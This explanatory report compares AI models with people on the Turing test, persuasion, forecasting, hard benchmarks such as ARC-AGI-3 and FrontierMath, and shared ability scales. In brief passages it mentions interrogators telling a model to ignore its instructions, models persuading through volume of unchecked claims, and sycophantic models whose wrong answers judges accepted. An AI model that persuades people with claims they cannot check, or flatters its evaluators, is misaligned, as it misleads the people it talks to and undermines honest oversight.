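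GPT-4.5 did better than the average participant at seeming human to other participants. We can't tell from the study whether the model could fool the best judges. Interrogators who knew more about language models or often used chatbots weren't consistently more accurate. The most accurate were the few who said something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Jones and Bergen suggest trying longer conversations, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers, any of which might lower the model's win rate.

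### Persuasion: past the average and the champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models from four companies with five groups of people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a model, and rated the policy again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The researchers measured how far each persuader moved the ratings, relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

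| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in points | Models' lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected online workers | 87 | Did best in a tournament of 1,154 workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice, and typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the policies and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
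| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. The most persuasive person in each group won £1,000, except in the group of random workers. The coaching tool also showed debaters what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to rule out luck.

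People differed much less from each other than they did from the models. In the first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate shift for each of the 275 persuaders. The highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the models. Because a handful of conversations is a noisy measure, their method moves each person's estimate towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates (43 debaters have two each) were above the models' by a statistically significant margin, compared with about 16 expected by chance alone.

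Most of the models' advantage came from how much they could write. A typical model reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second experiment, the researchers limited some of the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. These models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

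Models therefore beat the best people tested at persuasion by text, but not at persuading within 50 words. The first result matters more in practice, since nobody has to slow a model down. But the experiment made people slower than they might otherwise have been, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

The total number of claims a persuader made predicted their success better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up, much like the judges who accepted more wrong answers from models trained to please them.

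In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They first chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. However, giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than signing up for a monthly payment.

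The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the shift in opinion produced by the models had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the models nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. The experiments covered only text conversations between strangers, so a friend or a door-to-door canvasser might still do better than a model.

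### Forecasting: how ForecastBench works

On ForecastBench, models estimate the probability of events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have memorised the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, draws *dataset questions* from regularly updated data such as share prices, and *market questions* from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events.

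The *Brier score* measures the error of a forecast. If someone gives an event the probability *p*, the score is (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The final score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who always forecasts 50% gets 0.25 (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025). In March 2026 the Institute began reporting a *Brier Index*, which ranks forecasters in the same order but uses a scale from 0 to 100%. On this scale, always forecasting 50% gets 50%, and perfect foresight gets 100%.

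When ForecastBench appeared in 2024, models were behind superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists these early scores:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.121 |
| Best model, shown a human crowd's forecast | 0.122 |
| Best model, without the crowd's forecast | 0.136 |

The best model could match the public only with the help of other people's predictions.

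### Have models caught up with superforecasters?

In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* claimed that its system matched superforecasters, based partly on 498 older ForecastBench questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats tests on past events as unreliable, because a system can find the outcome while searching for background information.

Live results are better evidence. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters still led on both dataset and market questions in spring 2026. AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from the company Cassi AI had also become the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Cassi's system searches for recent information and combines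 the forecasts of several models.

The Institute says the results fit a tie better than a win for AI. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions, and that estimate becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions. On the other hand, the human score is the median of many people's forecasts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained that this was unfair to a single model, because combining forecasts usually cancels out some errors.

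Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters can see the current market price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's forecasters with those prices. By 11 August, 442 of them had done worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A program that copied the price would have done about as well as either, so their tie on these questions is weak evidence that they are equally good at forecasting.

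### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has a more recent human baseline. In its FutureEval contests, ten professional forecasters with strong records answer some of the same questions as AI programs, and the programs can't see their answers. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts and those of the ten best programs, then compares the two teams. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

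| Contest | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The programs showed no clear improvement for a year and then almost closed the gap. The professionals' lead in both 2026 contests was small enough to be luck. In spring, the two teams had only 99 questions in common, and Metaculus put the 95% range for the AI team's score at −4.87 to 2.37.

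The best individual forecasters in these contests are still people. Nine of the ten professionals beat every program in spring, and four did in summer. Luck strongly affects individual rankings, but the results suggest that programs do relatively better as a team. Adding weaker programs doesn't help. In summer, a team of all 274 programs scored −12.08.

Programs have done better in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. A program from Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third in the spring 2026 Cup, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). On 5 September, an AI won a seasonal Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that programs also finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars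 on computing power and data.

The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters, because the best may not enter. The Cup also rewards whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which gives an advantage to a program that can check the news all day. Telling the Future compares such results to exhibition matches, although its author works with Preseen.

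The FutureEval results of December 2026 are the best guide to how AI and human forecasters now compare. AI teams are about level with a team of professionals, but a few professionals still rank above every program.

Most questions in these contests are about whether something will happen in the next few months. Governments and companies often need to look years ahead, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them over such periods. Decision-makers also want to know what would happen if they chose a certain policy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that models did significantly worse on these conditional questions. A year later, experts in the field still thought the best superforecasters were ahead on them.

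## 2025 to 2026: tests set above what most people can do

Forecasting questions stay useful as models improve, because nobody knows the answers in advance. Researchers have tried to keep tests with answer keys useful by choosing tasks that models fail or that few people can do. Four such tests appeared between late 2024 and March 2026: Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath.

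### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. About 1,000 specialists wrote its 2,500 questions, which cover more than 100 subjects. One question is who Jason's maternal great-grandfather was in Greek mythology. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents the test as the last broad, fixed-answer academic exam that AI would need.

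According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the exam's makers gave each submitted question to leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer, and reviewers cut these to 2,500.

The low scores at launch were therefore partly a result of how the questions were selected. The models could answer roughly four-fifths of the questions the specialists tried on them, although some of those questions may have been rewordings of others. On the finished test, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored about 8%.

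This kind of selection also makes the first gains look larger than they are. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of correctly answering each of 1,000 questions. It misses about 700, and only those go into the test, so it starts with a score of zero. A second model with the same 30% chance, independent of the first model's results, would correctly answer about 210 of the 700. The best score would rise from 0 to 30% without any improvement in the models. In practice the effect is smaller, because models tend to miss the same questions.

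Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose quickly at first. In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 38.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 29.9%, according to a Korean newspaper article, *AI도 쩔쩔맨 ‘인류 마지막 시험’ 공개… 한국인도 출제* (전, 2026). By 12 February, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 48.4%. In September 2026, the best model scored 61.4% on the questions without pictures, which make up 87% of the test.

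The best score rose by about 3 points a month in the first year and 2 points a month after that. We would expect such a slowdown if the selection had exaggerated the early gains, but the comparison is rough because the September figure leaves out the picture questions. The makers had thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, but models took longer.

There is no good human score to compare these with. Live Science reports that experts score around 90% in their own fields, but cites no measurement. Even if that figure is right, it describes a panel of specialists, like the expert estimate for MMLU. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* says that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with fixed answers, but not the ability to do research.

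### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of coloured grids as ARC-AGI-1, but the solver often has to combine several rules or apply them in order. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the next test in the series, reports that people need about 300 seconds per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize tried the puzzles on more than 400 people with no training and kept only those that some of them could solve. The average person still got only 60% right.

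The first models scored about 3%. In the 2025 ARC Prize contest, which limited computing power, the winning program reached 24%. Larger models did far better without that limit. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 90.4% for that model in July 2026. The best score is now about 95%.

ARC Prize suspects that practice explains part of this rise. A company can have a model invent new puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful attempts. After millions of rounds, the model will have seen puzzles very similar to the secret ones, but not the secret ones themselves. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not name the test. The model's reasoning still matched the numbers to the colours that ARC puzzles use. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material,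 but it doesn't show how much that training raised its score.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

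The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the model finishes it in *a* moves, its score for the level is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets only 25% of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking between moves does not lower the score. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

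A model that scored 62.7% could therefore have finished every level with about 26% more moves than the baseline, since (1/1.26)² ≈ 0.63, or played some levels perfectly and failed others. The score is not the percentage of games the model won.

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept the game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among those who completed it. The baseline was stricter at launch, when it was set by the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

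The typical participant would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score, but we would expect a score like this when many people don't finish.

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves, so any level it finishes earns at least (1/5)² = 4%. An average of 0.5% means Opus 4.6 finished very few levels beyond the easy opening ones.

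Scores then rose quickly, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 later that month and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. Once a leading model worked out the rules of a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even in games they could win. This helps explain the sudden jumps, because understanding one more game can raise the score for that game from almost nothing to nearly full marks.

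The Decoder suggests that training aimed at such games may have contributed to Opus 5's gain, since Anthropic hasn't explained the gain and independent tests showed smaller improvements. ARC Prize deliberately made the secret games different from the public ones, which limits how much such training could help but doesn't rule out that it helped.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games with a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to a task. In ARC-AGI-3, the harness shows the model each new screen, carries out the model's moves and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see.

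In July, OpenAI showed that the test setup can greatly affect a model's score. ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and short notes. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used a summary instead of deleting text, as it does in its own products. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

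ARC Prize now reports two results. Its Standard harness gives models from every company the same simple interface and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to write. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that each company built for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares them at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
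|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize compares models on their Standard results so that differences between them can't come from different interfaces. Many reports ignored this and compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did so. The fair comparison is between Astra's Standard result of 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain in about two months.

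ARC Prize also worries that people can build their own knowledge of the games into a harness. A harness made at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0 on another. The Provider Adapter is different because its features weren't made for these games. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as the company reports them and their cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

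The Standard harness is better for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, who don't forget their reasoning after each move. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers earned about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they completed.

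### FrontierMath

FrontierMath tests mathematics well beyond school olympiads. Epoch AI launched it in late 2024 with funding from OpenAI. *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that more than 70 mathematicians took part and that the problems are kept unpublished to prevent contamination.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author wrote problems for the hardest level, explains that every answer at that level had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. A computer can check such an answer immediately, and nobody will guess it. But the format excludes problems that ask for a proof, and a model may find the right number without being able to prove it correct.

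The best score on FrontierMath at launch was 2%, and the people involved expected scores to stay below 5% for years. Within months, models scored 10 to 25%. Epoch AI then added Tier 4, which has 50 research-level problems. Each took a professor or postdoctoral researcher several weeks to develop, according to the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026).

The human baseline for FrontierMath comes from a 2025 contest, for which Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $70,000 grant. Teams of mathematicians tried a selection of the problems and collectively solved 35%. This figure combines the successes of all the teams, so a typical team did worse, but a specialist with weeks to spend on one problem might do much better. The contest didn't produce a human score for Tier 4.

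On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra missed one problem. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed 12 in June 2026. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43.

If all 19 of those problems had been impossible to get right, no model could have scored above 62% on the original Tier 4, so a score of 97.6% was possible only after the correction. But the correction can't explain most of the rise. The 2025 model scored 5% on 50 problems, which is two or three correct answers. Even if it had also been right on all 12 problems that Epoch AI later corrected, it would have scored only about a third on the new version.

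### How long the tests lasted

| Test | Appeared | Human reference | First best score | Latest best score | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | No measured score | 8% | 61.4%, text only | Not reached after 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 60%, average participant | 3% | About 95% | At most 16 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mid-2025 | None (35% for teams on a selection from FrontierMath) | 5% | 97.6%, corrected set | About 14 months |
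| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 48%, average tester on public games (OpenAI's estimate) | 0.5% | 62.7% Standard, 99.9% Provider Adapter | Under 6 months with the adapter |

These tests did not last longer than older, easier ones. Models took 20 months to pass the human score on SuperGLUE and about five years on ARC-AGI-1. However, models started with far lower scores on the newer tests, so they improved much more in the same time. Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longest of the four, although the Artificial Analysis index now uses only a selection of the exam's questions.

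In July, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, the newsletter writer Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. With the Provider Adapter, saturation took about two months.

Testers can also require that models never fail easy tasks, instead of making the tasks harder. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find simple, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar ones. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of individual questions correctly, but on average they got all four right in only 85.8% of groups.

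That drop is roughly what independent errors would produce, since 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89, so the models are about as consistent as their single-question scores imply. But a 3% error rate is high for tasks this easy, and 73% of the mistakes came from misreading pictures. ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't reveal this weakness, because its harness gives models each screen as text.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures that no one had proved or disproved as of August 2026, most of them posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open problems, taking only those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

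A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Two successes are too few to measure Astra's success rate well. If we treat the problems as a sample of similar ones, the 95% range is about 0.4% to 10%. But the two successes weren't lucky, because in repeated attempts with varying budgets Astra solved one of the problems six times out of six and the other four out of four.

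Those extra attempts also produced solutions to three more problems. One was a question Erdős asked in 1931 about sets of *n* whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two, 1, 2, 4 and so on, have this property, and the largest of them is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős thought that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes. This solution doesn't count towards Astra's score because it cost $405.

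Astra's five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing in total. Epoch AI reported that 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems all failed. When a company announces only its successes, which Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator", readers can't tell how many attempts failed.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. They show that AI can solve more of these problems than Astra did under Epoch AI's limits, but not how often AI would succeed for $300. Epoch AI doesn't count these solutions in any model's score.

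Using open problems as a test has advantages because no answer key can leak before someone finds a solution, and each solution is useful in itself. But the only human baseline is that mathematicians had solved none of the problems when the test began. A problem that experts have failed to solve for decades may need a deep new idea or only a small trick that everyone missed, so the number solved is a crude measure of ability. Some problems are also related. Three of the 68 concern different proposed values for the same unknown number, and seven concern one type of set, so a single insight could solve several at once.

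Checking the answers is difficult too. In the First Proof project, 30 experts reviewed 39 written solutions to 10 problems. Another Epoch AI test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, avoids this by requiring answers that a program can check, such as a graph with certain properties. But most research problems don't fit that format, and Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40% of the test's problems have no solution of the required kind.

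Lean makes checking proofs almost completely reliable. But a correct argument may depend on standard results that nobody has yet written in Lean, and the model then has to prove those as well. Scores may therefore understate the model's mathematical ability.

The test will also shrink as people and models solve more of it. Once a solution is public, later models may learn it in training, so Epoch AI plans to compare them only on problems still open when their training data ended. For a model trained after October 2026, at most 51 of the 68 problems would remain.

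## Placing models and people on one scale

No single test covers the full range of ability of models from 2020 to 2026. GPT-3 would have scored close to zero on FrontierMath, and GPT-6 Astra would probably answer almost every MMLU question correctly except the faulty ones, so neither test could measure the gap between them. Exam boards have a similar problem when students sit different papers. If enough students sit more than one paper, the boards can estimate how hard each paper was and how able each student is, and researchers now do the same with benchmarks and models.

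### The formula

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the study. Their formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. It is the item response model from earlier with a slope added, applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single question. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises with ability. If all the questions are about equally hard, a model that can answer one can answer most of them, so the slope is steep.

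Ho and colleagues used average scores because developers often don't publish a model's answers to individual questions. One drawback is that the number of benchmarks matters more than the number of questions. If someone split MMLU in half and entered the halves separately, MMLU would count twice.

### Three models and two tests

Suppose that three invented models have these scores:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
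|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | No score |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | No score | 73% |

A and C have no test in common, but both share one with B. Assume for now that both tests have a slope of 1, and set the difficulty of the easy test at 0. The formula then becomes *C* − *D* = ln(score / (1 − score)), and we can work through the table:

- A scores 50% on the easy test, so its ability is 0.
- B scores 88% on the easy test, and ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2, so its ability is 2.
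- B scores 27% on the hard test, and ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1, so the hard test's difficulty is 3.
- C scores 73% on the hard test, and ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, so its ability is 4.

The formula also predicts the missing scores. C would get 98% on the easy test, and A would get 5% on the hard one.

Now suppose that A also takes the hard test and gets 12%. A and B were 2 logits apart on the easy test, but on the hard test they are at −2 and −1, only 1 logit apart, so the hard test's slope must be 0.5 and its difficulty 4 instead of 3. C is still 1 logit above the hard test, but each logit now corresponds to 2 units of ability, so C's estimated ability rises from 4 to 6 even though its score hasn't changed. A single result from the weakest model caused this change in the strongest model's estimate, which shows how uncertain these distances are when few models have taken both tests.

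Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so a computer searches for the values that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They also had to choose a zero and a unit for the scale, because the predictions stay the same if every ability and difficulty is raised by 10, or if they are all doubled and the slopes are halved. To fix both, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

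On this scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, o1 has 2.28 and GPT-5 has 2.65. These numbers mean little by themselves, so Ho and colleagues suggest comparing them with the gaps between familiar models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, and o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between them. The difficulty estimates for the newest tests are less reliable and probably too high, because nearly every model scores close to zero on them, where the curve is almost flat.

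### From this scale to the Epoch Capabilities Index

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for each model. It uses the same formula but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. With the abilities that Ho and colleagues give for GPT-5 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the conversion is

ECI ≈ 130 + 20 × (*C* − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81).

GPT-4 would therefore have an ECI of about 125. The published values differ a little and shift over time, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in.

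Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. Because of this difference, a model needs to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI-1, but about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI-1 is therefore better for separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful for comparing models over a wider range.

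The current version of the index also gives a range of plausible values for each model. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because its ability is hard to estimate from scores near 0% or 100%.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the ECI to an IQ test. A single value means nothing alone, but the difference between two models' values is meaningful, and in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But that equality depends on the assumed curve, and a different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well while putting the models at different distances from each other.

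### Entering people as if they were models

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the scale by treating each one as another model. For example, it entered the specialists' 81.2% on GPQA Diamond as one of the scores for a test-taker called "Domain Expert". It also estimated when the leading models reached each group's level.

| Group | Ability | Leading models reach it |
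|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | No date given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

A *committee* is a group whose members pool their answers or work as a team. Domain experts scored level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and skilled generalists scored just below Claude 3 Opus. GPT-5 was the strongest model in the data, with an ability of 2.81. These ability scores can't be compared with the ones Ho and colleagues estimated, because the Policy Lab used fewer benchmarks and set its zero point using ScienceQA instead of WinoGrande.

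By these figures, models gained 0.99 units in the 14 months between the first two crossings and 1.00 in the next 15, and they are projected to gain another 1.99 in 29 months. Those are rates of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.82 units a year. The rates are similar because the Policy Lab calculated the dates by fitting a straight line to the abilities of the top three models over time, and any points on a straight line show the same speed, so they are not evidence of steady progress. On the same line, models would have reached the level of the committee of experts in about November 2025.

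### How reliable are the human levels?

Each human level depends on two to four scores:

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| Average human | 34.5% on MMLU, 88.4% on ScienceQA, perhaps 79.7% on TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
| Skilled generalist | 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, 96.8% on GSM8K (school maths problems), 40% on MATH, 72.4% on OSWorld (using a computer) |
| Domain expert | 81.2% and 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, 89.8% on MMLU |
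| Committee of domain experts | 35% on FrontierMath, 79.6% on PRBench Finance (professional finance tasks) |
| Top performer | 90% on MATH, 90% on GeoBench (working out where a photograph was taken) |

Most of these levels have problems. The Policy Lab lists TriviaQA both as a source for the average human and as one of the tests it removed, so that level may depend on only two scores. One is the crowd workers' MMLU score, which was mostly guesswork. The curve starts at 0% rather than at the 25% expected from chance, so lucky guesses count as ability. The 89.8% on MMLU is an estimate, and the 79.6% on PRBench Finance is how often experts agreed with each other.

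The top-performer level has the weakest support. Its MATH score comes from the olympiad gold medallist whom o1 passed in September 2024, so that score alone would put top performers below the best models of 2025. Their high position must come mainly from GeoBench, where the score is from the game's top player. GeoBench is also one of the tests that fit a single scale poorly. Ho and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models did better on it than their general ability predicted, and several of Anthropic's Claude models did worse. The projection for October 2027 therefore depends heavily on one person's score for recognising places.

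The Policy Lab gives a 95% range of May 2027 to March 2028 for this crossing but says the range doesn't account for uncertainty about the top performers' level. With models improving by 0.82 units a year, changing that level by half a unit would shift the date by about seven months, enough to take it outside the range.

### When the average person outranks the experts

The Policy Lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-1, WinoGrande and SimpleBench (a set of common-sense puzzles), because they are easy for people and have been hard for models. When it included them, the average human ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

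The invented models show how this can happen. In the first version, C has an ability of 4 and the hard test has a difficulty of 3. If C gets only 27% on an added puzzle test, the puzzles have a difficulty of 5. Crowd workers take only the puzzles and get 95%. Since ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 3, their ability is 8. Experts take only the hard test and get 73%, so their ability is 4. The crowd workers therefore rank far above the experts, although the two groups never took the same test and the puzzles are rated as difficult only because models do badly on them.

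Part of the problem is missing data. Researchers mostly give easy tests to crowd workers and hard ones to specialists, so the formula has no data showing that specialists would also do well on the easy tests. To see how much this mattered, the Policy Lab filled in some of the missing scores, assuming that skilled generalists and experts would get 100% on any test where average people had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, but the average human still ranked higher than seemed right. The Policy Lab thinks the remaining error probably also comes from missing data, because almost no one has measured how average people do on hard tests.

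More data would put the human groups in a sensible order, but it wouldn't solve the problem of comparing people with models. If ability is a single number, a test-taker with more of it should score higher on every test. This is roughly true of people, since someone who can solve doctoral-level chemistry problems can almost always answer common-sense questions too. But models often beat experts on some tasks and fail on others that most people find easy, a pattern known as *jaggedness*.

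BIG-bench gives good evidence of jaggedness. PaLM beat the average rater overall but lost on about a third of the 58 tasks. Both had scores on every task, so missing data can't explain the result. Some of those losses may be luck, but a scale that gave PaLM and the average rater one score each would predict that PaLM wins on all 58.

A model's position relative to people therefore depends on which tests we include. Removing the eight tests was reasonable for measuring technical and scientific ability, and the Policy Lab says its main results apply only to those abilities. But the eight included many of the tests on which people did best compared with models. December 2022 is an estimate of when models passed the average person on technical questions, and we can infer little from it about when, or whether, they did so on common sense.

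### Why one number works better for models

A single scale works better for comparing models with each other than for comparing them with people, because models have tended to improve at many things at once. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation, and its main weights were all positive, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

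The next most important pattern separated models that were good at using computers but weaker at vision and advanced maths from models with the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Claude models were at one end and GPT-5 at the other, so Burnham named it "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant, but it matches the errors in Ho and colleagues' predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse.

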